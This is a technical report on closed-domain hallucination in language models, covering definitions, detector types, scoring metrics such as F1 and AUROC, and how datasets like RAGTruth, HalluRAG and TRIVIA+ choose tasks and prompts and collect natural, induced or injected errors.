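# Closed-domain hallucination datasets for testing detectors across several language models

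## What closed-domain hallucination is and how a detector is tested

Large language models often work from a supplied text, such as a report to summarise or manuals for answering a customer's question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. A closed-domain hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that the supplied text does not support. A hallucination detector finds such statements automatically. To test one, researchers collect answers, label those that contain hallucinations, and compare the detector's output with the labels. Many datasets include answers from several language models so that the result does not depend on a single model.

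The supplied text is the context, and the model that writes the answer is the generator. Suppose the context is this:

> The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. It carries two railway tracks.

A user asks about the bridge's opening and tells the generator to rely on this text alone. Here are three possible answers:

- A: "It opened in 1890."
- B: "It opened in 1898."
- C: "It opened in 1890. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it."

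The context supports A and contradicts B. The second sentence of C is true, but nothing in the context supports it, so B and C both contain a closed-domain hallucination. An answer is faithful if the context supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. A is faithful and factual, B is neither, and C is factual but not faithful. If we asked the same question without the context, only B would still be an error. It would then be an open-domain hallucination, which is a false claim about the world made with no supplied text to check it against.

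Contexts can also be wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. The paper argues that the faithfulness/factuality distinction hides such cases because it automatically counts any correct answer as faithful. That follows only if factuality determines faithfulness, which the definitions don't require.

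Unfaithful statements can also be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the context, as B does, while an extrinsic error adds something that the context can neither confirm nor refute, as C does. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses these definitions. The terms became standard in research on summarisation, where Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined them slightly differently in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary described his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the system misused material from the article, although the article never denies outright that Khan had held the office. Another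 system added the election year, 2016, which the article does not give. They count this as extrinsic, and also as a factual hallucination because the year is correct.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinctions into symbols. They wrote them for quiz questions with short reference answers, but the notation carries over if $R$ stands for the context and $c$ for a single claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the context gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. An extrinsic addition is a claim for which neither holds. An answer $a$ then fails the test of faithfulness if at least one of its claims lacks support:

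$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c\right]$$

The function equals 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, so A gets 0 while B and C get 1. Their alternative criterion, $y_{\text{fact}}$, equals 1 only if some claim contradicts $R$ or is a specific factual claim that is untrue. C's label changes to 0 under this criterion.

### Where the words come from, and who uses them differently

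OpenAI was using "hallucination" in the closed-domain sense by 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people check outputs on tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT, which they had trained on human preferences, did so in 21%.

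The terms "closed-domain" and "open-domain" hallucination come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A footnote in the appended system card (a document on the model's risks) calls a hallucination closed-domain when the model is told to use only a given context but makes up extra information. It calls one open-domain when the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any input context. OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucination using human raters and GPT-4 itself as a classifier. It measured open-domain hallucination starting from real outputs that had been flagged as untrue. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

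Later that year, Friel and Sanyal (2023) adopted both terms in *ChainPoll*, citing the GPT-4 report. They also built RealHall, a suite of test datasets with a closed half and an open half. They define closed-domain hallucination as inconsistency between the generated text and a reference text in the prompt. This definition includes contradictions like B, which OpenAI's footnote does not clearly cover because it refers to extra information. The wider definition is more useful, because a wrong date in a summary misleads readers whether it was added or replaced the right one.

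Open-domain hallucination also has a competing definition, based on the model's training data rather than on truth. In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) call a statement an open-domain hallucination if it has no grounding in what the model learned in training. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define the older term "extrinsic" hallucination in a similar way. In their example, a user asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. The model names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. The answer is false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. They also define "intrinsic" hallucination differently, as whatever the input contradicts or fails to support, which includes both B and C. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)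 adopts this newer usage.

Defining open-domain hallucination against the training data has the advantage that the data is a definite body of text, while truth can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial. This definition also separates outdated information the model learned from information it made up, and the two need different remedies. But answers are hard to label this way because companies often keep their training data private, and Ridder and Schilling themselves say that this makes open-domain hallucinations hard to detect. Bang and colleagues work around the problem by assuming that Wikipedia was in the training data and by asking about things that do not exist. The discussion below uses OpenAI's sense, in which open-domain means false about the world, because a labeller can usually look that up. OpenAI's later essay *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination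 more narrowly than its 2023 footnote, as a confident answer that is not true, which excludes C.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these usages by requiring researchers to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can observe, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. In its hypothetical example, the context says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked for the address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on open-domain questions might not. In closed-domain work, the context takes precedence even when it contradicts the facts.

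### What the detectors need

Detectors differ in the inputs they need. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether the context supports the answer, so it needs both texts but nothing from inside the generator. ChainPoll, the judge that Friel and Sanyal proposed, asks gpt-3.5-turbo, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, typically five times, and its score is the share of responses that call the answer a hallucination. An entailment model, such as TRUE, needs the same two texts but is trained specifically to decide whether the first implies the second. Fine-tuned classifiers are trained on labelled hallucinations and can mark individual words. LettuceDetect is one, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) uses its approach to train detectors for 30 European languages. Consistency methods run the generator again on the same prompt and measure how far the answers agree,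 without comparing them directly with the context. They assume that invented details vary from run to run. SelfCheckGPT, one such method, used 20 additional runs in its main experiments. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while producing its output. Ridder and Schilling trained probes on single sentences and reached accuracies of up to 75%.

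The first four kinds are black-box detectors, which need only text and so can check a commercial model behind an online interface. Probes are white-box detectors. This report also classes methods that read the probabilities the generator assigned to its words as white-box, though Ridder and Schilling call them gray-box. Some probes can run on a second, openly available model instead of the generator. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, warn that this changes the signal and that researchers should report it. They also describe consistency as only an indirect proxy for factual support. In closed-domain work, for example, a generator can misread a table the same way 20 times, producing answers that are consistent but wrong.

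A dataset of contexts, answers and labels is enough to test a judge or an entailment model. Testing a consistency method also requires the exact prompt and a generator that can still be run, and testing a probe requires the generator's weights or a record of its activations.

### Scoring a detector on ten answers

Most detectors output a number for each answer, higher for a more likely hallucination. Suppose that a dataset holds ten answers, four of them hallucinated, and that a detector gives them these scores:

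| Answer | Detector's score | Label | Flagged at 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | hallucinated | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | hallucinated | yes |
| 3 | 0.80 | clean | yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | hallucinated | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | clean | yes |
| 6 | 0.40 | clean | no |
| 7 | 0.30 | hallucinated | no |
| 8 | 0.20 | clean | no |
| 9 | 0.15 | clean | no |
| 10 | 0.05 | clean | no |

With a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags five answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

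$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

If the threshold is raised to 0.85, the detector flags only answers 1 and 2. Precision rises to 1.00, recall falls to 0.50, and F1 stays at 0.67. The higher threshold eliminates the two false alarms but misses two errors instead of one. A newspaper and a hospital might well choose different thresholds, but F1 can't guide that choice because it is the same for both settings.

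AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Four hallucinated and six clean answers make 24 pairs. Answers 1 and 2 each outscore all six clean answers, answer 4 outscores five, and answer 7 outscores three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average. Friel and Sanyal report an average AUROC of 0.789 for ChainPoll on the closed half of RealHall, 0.675 for the best version of SelfCheckGPT and 0.593 for the TRUE entailment model.

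Some of these measures depend on the base rate, which is the share of answers that contain a hallucination. Adding 54 clean answers, with scores spread like those of the first six, lowers the base rate from 40% to about 6%. AUROC and recall do not change, but the detector now raises 20 false alarms alongside its three correct flags, so precision falls from 0.60 to 0.13. The F1 that a detector gets by flagging every answer also depends on the base rate, and for the original ten answers it is 0.57.

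### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

It is natural to speak of a detector's accuracy as one speaks of a car's top speed. Belikova and Rykov argue that this is a mistake, and write the score as a function of two things, the detector $d$ and the benchmark $B$ (the dataset together with its rules for scoring):

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

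Each item in the benchmark consists of an input $x$, a generated answer $y$, the evidence $E$ (for closed-domain work, the context) and a label $\ell$. The detector processes the first three, and $\Pi$ converts its output into the form the benchmark requires, for instance by turning a score of 0.70 into the verdict "hallucinated" at a threshold of 0.5. The metric $\mu$ compares the verdict with the label, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over items. The formula is best read as a schema, because taken literally it fits accuracy better than F1 or AUROC, which are not averages over single answers.

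The benchmark itself has six parts, $B=(D,p,g,\mathcal{L},\lambda,\mu)$:

- $D$ is the distribution of items: which contexts, tasks and generators appear, and in what proportions.
- $p$ is provenance, or how the hallucinations got there. A natural hallucination is an error that a generator made while doing its task normally. An induced one is also the generator's own, but under conditions arranged to make errors likely. An injected one is an error that somebody wrote into the text on purpose, or told a model to write. (Belikova and Rykov call these natural, semi-natural and synthetic.)
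- $g$ is granularity, the unit that carries a label: the whole answer, a single claim, or a span, which is the exact stretch of words at fault.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of available labels, from a plain yes or no to a list of error types.
- $\lambda$ is the rule by which annotators assign them.
- $\mu$ is the metric.

Changing $\lambda$ alone can change the label for answer C. Under a strict rule, the sentence about Fowler and Baker is a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions from background knowledge if they were true, so an annotator who followed them would mark C as clean. A detector that flags C would therefore be scored as right on a benchmark that uses the strict rule and wrong on one that follows Maynez and colleagues.

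Friel and Sanyal found that the same method can do well on one dataset and poorly on another because the distribution of the data differs. GPTScore rates an answer by how improbable its wording is under a language model. It does well on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that older and weaker systems wrote, and they reproduced that result. On the closed half of RealHall, its AUROC was 0.558, not far above chance. They attribute the SummEval result to a strong model scoring the text of weak ones, an advantage that disappears once a strong modern model both writes and scores the answers. Belikova and Rykov accordingly treat scores from two benchmarks as directly comparable only when the target, unit, labels, conversion, metric and mix of items are compatible enough.

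Validity concerns which conclusions a score supports. Valjakka and colleagues ask whether labels measure what the researchers meant to measure. If a team wants to catch falsehoods but its labelling procedure penalises every unsupported addition, a high score reflects the wrong skill. The same question applies to the other parts of the benchmark. ChainPoll's score of 0.789 directly supports only the conclusion that, in two particular datasets, the method usually ranked hallucinated answers above clean ones. Someone who wants to use it on hospital discharge letters also has to assume that the errors there resemble those in the datasets, and needs to know the base rate to predict its precision. Concluding that ChainPoll would catch false claims about the world takes a larger assumption, because the labels record whether a reference text supports each answer, not whether that text is true.

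## Choosing the documents, questions and prompts

Anyone building a dataset has to choose the tasks, documents and prompt wording before any model writes an answer, and each choice affects the detectors' scores. ChainPoll's AUROC of 0.789, for example, is an average over two sets of questions, one about Covid-19 and the other about facts and figures in short passages. If the test had used news articles instead, the errors and their base rate would have been different.

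### Which tasks to include

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected answers to 2,965 inputs from three tasks, and many later studies of detectors use this dataset. For 989 inputs, they sampled questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches with matching passages. They kept only questions about daily life, such as how to prepare for an ultrasound, and only three passages per question, to make the annotators' work easier. Another 1,033 inputs are Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife businesses, from which the generator writes an overview of the business. Each record lists attributes such as parking and Wi-Fi in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields, and includes up to three customer reviews. The other 943 inputs are news articles to summarise, two thirds of them from the CNN/Daily Mail collection.

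The hallucination rate depends heavily on the task. In RAGTruth, the generators hallucinated in 69% of the business overviews, compared with 29% of the answers to questions and 30% of the summaries. As a result, more than half of all the hallucinated responses are descriptions of restaurants and bars. Some of the errors in the overviews come from the record format, because generators often treat a field marked "null", which means unknown, as a "no". About 18% of the hallucinated spans in the overviews involve such fields.

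This makes scores hard to compare across tasks. When Niu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as a judge, its F1 was 0.78 on the overviews and 0.46 on the answers to questions. Flagging every overview in the dataset would give an F1 of 0.81, so the higher score on overviews does not necessarily mean that GPT-4-turbo checks them better.

Friel and Sanyal required the tasks in RealHall to challenge even the best models of the time, be relevant to practical use, and together cover a wide range of abilities. The closed half combines two existing datasets. COVID-QA contains questions about Covid-19 with reference documents, which Friel and Sanyal replaced with the top four results from a search over 250,000 passages to mimic a real RAG system. DROP asks questions that require reasoning over several facts in a passage, such as subtracting one number from another.

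They rejected collections for training models to follow instructions as unrealistic, since few users ask a model to "generate a question, given a collection of facts". They rejected NarrativeQA, which asks about the plots of books and films, because the supplied summary could not answer too many of its questions. GPT-4 flagged 12% of the official correct answers as hallucinated, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's answers. They also rejected summarisation because it was too easy. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of the old summaries in SummEval, but in only 3% of those that ChatGPT wrote for the same articles. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated in under 6% of its summaries in RAGTruth.

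Choosing only tasks that models find hard makes a dataset less realistic. For example, a dataset that excludes summarisation because models are fairly good at it leaves out an ordinary use. Hard tasks yield more errors for the same labelling effort, which helps when comparing detectors, but they are a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in a product that summarises news.

Detector rankings can change between just two tasks. The TRUE entailment model had an AUROC of 0.727 on COVID-QA but 0.459 on DROP, which is worse than chance, for an average of 0.593. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.686 on COVID-QA and 0.665 on DROP, so it ranked below TRUE on the first dataset and above it on the second. TRUE probably did worse on DROP because checking an answer there takes the same arithmetic as producing it, and TRUE's training did not prepare it for that.

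### Facts the generator has not seen

MS MARCO dates from 2016 and DROP from 2019, so a generator may have met their questions and answers in training. It can then answer correctly from memory without using the context at all. Ridder and Schilling designed HalluRAG to prevent this by using only recent facts. They built it in five steps:

1. They took English Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024 and extracted sentences of more than 50 characters that cite at least one reference. They discarded a sentence if any date in its references was older than the cut-off.
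2. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and quoted the answer from it. An automatic check confirmed that the quotation really occurs in the sentence.
3. They put each question into two prompts. The answerable prompt contains the passage with the answer, while the unanswerable one contains an unrelated passage from another article. They also varied the format at random, with three prompt templates, passages of 350, 550 or 750 characters, and one, three or five passages per prompt.
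4. Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B answered the prompts, mostly in compressed versions that store the model's weights with fewer bits. For each sentence of an answer, Ridder and Schilling saved some of the model's internal activations.
5. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by deciding whether it conflicts with the passage, whether the passage supports it, whether it contains factual information and whether it fails to give a clear answer. A fixed table converts the four decisions into a label.

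The result is 19,731 labelled sentences. To check the labels, Ridder and Schilling compared GPT-4o's decisions with human labels for 274 sentences. GPT-4o matched the human labels on all but six sentences, which Ridder and Schilling considered debatable, giving an accuracy of 97.8%.

Under the conversion table, "I don't know" counts as clean if the prompt is unanswerable but as a hallucination if the passage contains the answer. Many other datasets would not count the second case as a hallucination because the refusal, though unhelpful and wrong about the passage, contains no made-up information.

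Using documents newer than the models makes it easier to tell where a correct answer came from. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B were both released in 2023, so they could not have learned a fact that first appeared in 2024. If either model correctly answers a question about such a fact, it almost certainly used the passage, barring a lucky guess. Any specific answer it gives without the passage is made up.

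The control covers only the fact in question. A model asked about a new statue of Queen Elizabeth II can still add details about the Queen from its training data, and the recency of the source does not help distinguish these from invented details. A recent source can also report something old, which may already be in the model's training data. A model trained in 2025 was probably trained on the same Wikipedia articles, so adding a newer generator requires newer sentences. The design also mostly excludes cases where the context contradicts the model's training data, such as a passage that gives the wrong founding date for Google. Such conflicts are common when a company uses RAG to supply updated prices or rules.

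The best probes that Ridder and Schilling trained on this dataset reached about 75% accuracy for Mistral-7B and 66% for Llama-2-7B. Those for Llama-2-13B stayed at chance, which was 50% because the data were balanced. Probes trained and tested only on unanswerable prompts did far better, reaching close to 100% for Mistral-7B, but they mainly had to tell a refusal from an attempt to answer, which is much easier than checking a claim against a passage. On answerable prompts alone, the Mistral-7B probes reached about 70%. *LUMINA* (2025), which proposes another detector for RAG, uses only the answerable part of HalluRAG for this kind of test.

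The probes also failed to generalize to RAGTruth, where the Mistral-7B probes scored 55–57% and the Llama-2-7B probes were near chance. Ridder and Schilling suspect overfitting and call for more varied prompts. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o's questions closely follow the wording of the passages, whereas real users ask questions without having seen the text.

### How much the prompt template matters

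One of HalluRAG's three templates comes from LangChain's public prompt library. It tells the generator to use the retrieved context, keep the answer short and admit when it does not know. The other two are longer and explicitly instruct it to use only the supplied text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 32% to 40% of its sentences with the LangChain template, depending on the compression, and in around 16% with one of the stricter templates. (The paper's detailed results differ slightly, at 31–41% and 17–18%.) Since Ridder and Schilling assigned the templates at random, the template must account for most of the gap, but they did not test which part of the wording is responsible.

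The LangChain template does not forbid outside knowledge. Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a hallucination is closed-domain only if the model was told to use just the given context, so some of the extra "hallucinations" may be additions that the prompt allowed.

A dataset with a single template therefore tests the model and template together, and its base rate of hallucination can be far from that of a system with a different prompt. If the base rate fell from 40% to 16%, the detector's F1 in the ten-answer example would drop from 0.67 to 0.43.

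Changing the template can reverse which of two generators hallucinates more. With the LangChain template, the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 41% of its sentences and the 4-bit version of Llama-2-13B in 16%. With one of the stricter templates, the figures were 13% and 20%. Llama-2-13B behaved erratically throughout the study, so this may be an extreme case.

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues used one basic prompt per task, with small adjustments for each model. For question answering, they told the models to answer strictly from the passages and gave them a sentence to use when refusing. For business overviews, they told the models not to make up information, while for summaries they set only a word limit. Comparing tasks therefore also means comparing prompts. The wording is unlikely to explain why the overviews have so many errors, since their prompt is stricter than the one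 for summaries, but RAGTruth cannot show how much a better prompt would have helped.

It is less clear whether a new template makes hallucinations harder to recognise. Ridder and Schilling trained probes for Llama-2-7B without one of the three templates, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. But they tested on all three templates, and only a third of the test items used the one left out of training. A six-point loss on those items would have lowered overall accuracy by only two points.

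### How long the context is

RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words and never exceed 1,749. Within that range, the average number of hallucinated spans per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of the articles to 0.44 for the longest third, while the other two tasks showed no trend with length.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, extended the range with TRIVIA+, a dataset that takes its questions and reference texts from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, COVID-QA and DROP. All of these sources except Natural Questions also appear in RAGTruth or RealHall, so the datasets are not fully independent. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 labelled answers. Its median context length is 2,800 characters, as long as the longest context in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and its longest context is 94,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 words.

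To find enough errors, Chen and colleagues put the questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer had almost no words in common with the official one (a ROUGE score below 0.1). Two other models then answered the same questions. Selecting questions this way raised the share of hallucinated answers to about 35%, so that figure is not a reliable measure of how often the models normally hallucinate. The filter may also remove subtle errors, such as an answer that copies the correct sentence but changes one word. Chen and colleagues found that detectors performed about equally well on answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and between 0.01 and 0.1, but both groups are below the cut-off, so the comparison cannot show what the filter removed.

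Every detector they tested had a lower F1 on contexts of more than 5,000 characters:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
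| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| *Share of answers hallucinated* | *40.0%* | *36.6%* | *27.8%* |

The last row shows that long contexts have a lower hallucination rate across the whole dataset, which complicates the result because F1 tends to fall with the base rate. If the plain LLM judge had the same recall and false-alarm rate at every length, the change in base rate alone would lower its F1 by about 0.09, which is all of its observed loss. The fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT with Claude lost more than 0.2, too much for the base rate to explain. The fine-tuned model was also at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of the examples out of its training. The sources also have different hallucination rates, from 14% for COVID-QA to 50% for DROP, and they probably contribute unequally to the three length groups. Long contexts seem to hurt most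 of these detectors, but the evidence that they hurt a plain judge is weak.

Long texts can also require too much memory for some white-box methods. ReDeEP, which compares how much a model relies on the context with how much it relies on its stored knowledge, has to keep the model's full attention matrices, which grow with the square of the text length. Between 14% and 22% of the test answers in TRIVIA+ needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics card has. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5.

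### Conversations, other languages and agents

The four datasets best represent a single English question on a public subject, answered from a few short passages, which is close to what a search assistant does. They are less representative of questions about a company's internal documents, where the vocabulary is specialised and the model has no background knowledge. RAGBench partly fills this gap. According to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it has about 100,000 examples from twelve datasets in five domains, including DelucionQA, whose questions are about car manuals. None of the four main datasets covers conversations, languages other than English, or agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system.

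In a conversation, the context includes what both sides have already said. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the context at turn $n$ as $H_n \cup \mathcal{P}_n$, where $H_n$ is the dialogue so far and $\mathcal{P}_n$ is the set of passages retrieved for the current question. An answer must not contradict either part, but only the passages can support a new factual claim. Otherwise, a chatbot's earlier mistake would count as evidence for the same claim in a later answer.

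Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o play both customer and assistant in dialogues of four to eight turns about Korean financial documents. The simulated customer uses pronouns and leaves words out, as people do in chat. For unanswerable questions, the passages are on a similar topic but lack the needed information, which is much closer to a real search failure than HalluRAG's unrelated passages. The test set has 808 dialogues, half of them with an injected hallucination. Each of those has only one error, so the dataset cannot be used to test how well detectors work when a mistake in the second turn affects the fifth.

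*DetectorEval*, a dataset in *HalluDetect* (2025), uses real conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for consumer complaints. There are only 115, but they average seven turns and four hallucinations each. The annotators worked with the paper's own detector, so the labels may miss errors that the detector missed. Larger collections exist for testing generators. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes one, mtRAG, which has 110 human-written conversations divided into 842 tasks. Its successor, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), adds 666 tasks, many with unanswerable or unclear questions, but all are in English.

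The easiest way to cover another language is to translate an English dataset. For *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025), a set of detectors for Turkish, researchers translated RAGTruth with Google's Gemma 3 model, which took about 12 hours per language. The translated questions and documents still concern American restaurants and English-language news. Cho and colleagues argue that translation is not enough for Korean finance. No English source covers *jeonse*, a Korean lease in which the tenant pays a large deposit instead of monthly rent, and many Korean financial terms of Chinese origin have several meanings.

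Other projects start from texts in the target language or cover several languages at once. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* builds on MultiWikiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions in many languages, and *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) covers English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that Mu-SHROOM has hallucinated spans in 14 languages, including Basque and Farsi. But Chen and colleagues do not class Mu-SHROOM as a test of faithfulness to a context, so it does not fill the gap in closed-domain data.

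An agent's hallucination may be an action instead of a statement. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Oslo without giving a date, and the agent enters 3 May. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests for this kind of error. A simulated user reveals details gradually while a hidden list records which ones the agent has received. If the agent fills in a detail the user has not supplied, a program labels it a hallucination. These automatic labels matched human judgement 89% of the time, and a human annotator then corrected the labels in the test data. The researchers chose scenarios that reliably trigger such errors, so the base rate is again artificial.

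*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from existing records of agents at work and injected errors in planning, tool calls and the reading of tool results. The best of 14 language models recognised whether a record contained a hallucination with 72% accuracy in English and 65% in Chinese, where guessing would give about 50%. *AgentHallu* (2026) provides 693 annotated records, in which detectors must find the step where the error began. For *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), experts annotated records of several agents working together on industrial tasks. The best classifier trained on whole records had an AUROC of only 0.689, and nearly half of the hallucinated records contained more than one type of error. A dataset that labels only the agent's final answer would miss earlier errors that left no trace in that answer.

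## Natural, induced and injected hallucinations

A dataset also needs answers that contain errors. Researchers can collect a model's ordinary answers and look for natural hallucinations, induce the model to make errors, or inject errors into text that had none. The method affects the cost, the kinds of error and the base rate. It can also change a detector's score. One fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on injected errors and about 0.67 on natural ones.

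### Collecting natural errors

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave each of their 2,965 inputs to six language models, which produced nearly 18,000 answers. Annotators marked the words that the context did not support. Nobody chose the errors in advance, so they reflect the models, tasks and prompts. Belikova and Rykov consider natural errors closest to what a deployed system produces, but researchers have little control over their number or type.

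Annotators also have to read all the clean answers. That was manageable for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where 29% of the answers contained an error, but errors can be much rarer. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews of machine-learning papers with the papers themselves and found 20 reviews that misstated the paper, or about one in 58.

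RAGTruth's answers are natural, but researchers chose the questions. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) argue that such questions are often simpler and less varied than the ones people ask chatbots. They built their dataset, AuthenHallu, from a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with two questions and two answers, and removed unsafe, duplicate and incomplete ones, which left about 48,000. They grouped the questions by topic, dropped the groups about stories and code because errors there are hard to judge objectively, and sampled 400 conversations from the other groups in proportion to their size. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31%. The rate was 60% for maths and number problems.

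Few of these errors are closed-domain. In 157 cases the answer conflicts with facts about the world. Another 85 answers conflict with the user's request, as when someone asked how to make amphetamines and the model explained what amphetamines are. Only nine conflict with the conversation or with themselves. AuthenHallu is therefore more useful for studying open-domain errors than closed-domain ones. An equally authentic closed-domain dataset would need conversations in which users supply documents, and many such documents are private.

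### Labelling only some of the answers

Since labelling is expensive, some teams label only the answers they expect to be most informative. FaithBench, published by Forrest Bao and colleagues in 2025, consists of summaries on which popular detectors had disagreed. Human experts labelled them using finer categories than yes or no. Even the best detectors reached only about 50% accuracy on this dataset.

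Selection alone can produce such a figure. Suppose that two detectors each judge 90% of 1,000 summaries correctly and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 180 summaries, and exactly one detector will be right on each, so their average accuracy on the selected summaries is 50%. It would also be 50% if both detectors were 70% or 99% accurate on the full set. With more than two detectors, the average need not be exactly 50%, but selection still removes the cases that all of them get right. FaithBench's accuracies therefore apply only to hard cases and don't show how often a detector errs on ordinary summaries. Selection can also distort rankings. If a third detector in the example was also 90% accurate, made errors independently of the other two and wasn't used in the selection, it would still score 90% on the selected summaries, well above two detectors that are equally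 accurate on the full set.

For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which a commercial model's answer had a word-overlap (ROUGE) score below 0.1, a filter that does not involve detectors. Annotators found only 18% of that model's answers to these questions unfaithful, compared with 41% for Gemma-7B and 43% for Mixtral 8x7B on the same questions. A low score often just means that the model worded a correct answer differently from the reference answer.

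Chen and colleagues checked for bias only among answers that passed the filter, splitting them at a score of 0.01. The fine-tuned detector's AUROC was 0.775 for the lower scores and 0.723 for the higher ones. SelfCheckGPT's went from 0.791 to 0.772 with one model and stayed at 0.722 with another. They consider these differences too small to suggest a bias, but the fine-tuned detector's small drop may be a sign that errors could be harder to detect in answers closer to the official wording.

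### Inducing errors

Another way to get more errors per labelled answer is to give the generator a harder task. PsiloQA, which Belikova and Rykov class as "semi-natural", withholds the context needed to answer its questions. HaluEval-Wild uses real user queries selected as likely to make a model fail. Ridder and Schilling's unanswerable prompts, which contain an unrelated passage, have a similar effect.

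The generator still writes the errors in its own words. But as Belikova and Rykov point out, the dataset contains too many of the failures that its particular conditions provoke. PsiloQA's method also rules out some typical closed-domain errors. A generator that was not given the context cannot misread it, for example by taking a date from the wrong sentence or treating an empty field in a business record as a "no". Its mistakes are closer to open-domain hallucinations, even if a labeller later checks them against a text.

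The boundary between induced and injected hallucinations is not always clear. FaithEval uses contexts written to be inconsistent, lack the answer or contradict known facts. Belikova and Rykov call the dataset synthetic because its contexts were constructed. But if such a context misleads a model, the model itself produces the error in its answer, so the error is induced by the definitions used here.

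### Injecting errors

The simplest way to inject an error is to ask a language model to write one. HaluEval gave ChatGPT instructions such as "write a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect", as Ren and colleagues report, and then filtered the results. Its question-answering part has 20,000 examples, half of them hallucinated. The questions come from HotPotQA and require combining several facts.

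Other teams edit correct text. Qiu and colleagues built HALUCHECK, a dataset of about 42,000 pairs of original and edited texts in English and Chinese. They first measured which kinds of detail language models get wrong most often and found high error rates for numbers and dates. They then had three large models alter passages from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets by attributing facts to the wrong person or place, changing numbers, or inventing details. The edits have three levels of subtlety. One obvious edit turns an Israeli music duo formed in 2010 into a Norwegian duo formed in 1985, while a subtle one changes a single digit of a record's catalogue number. All three models scored every edited text, and the team kept only those that received a high enough score from each model.

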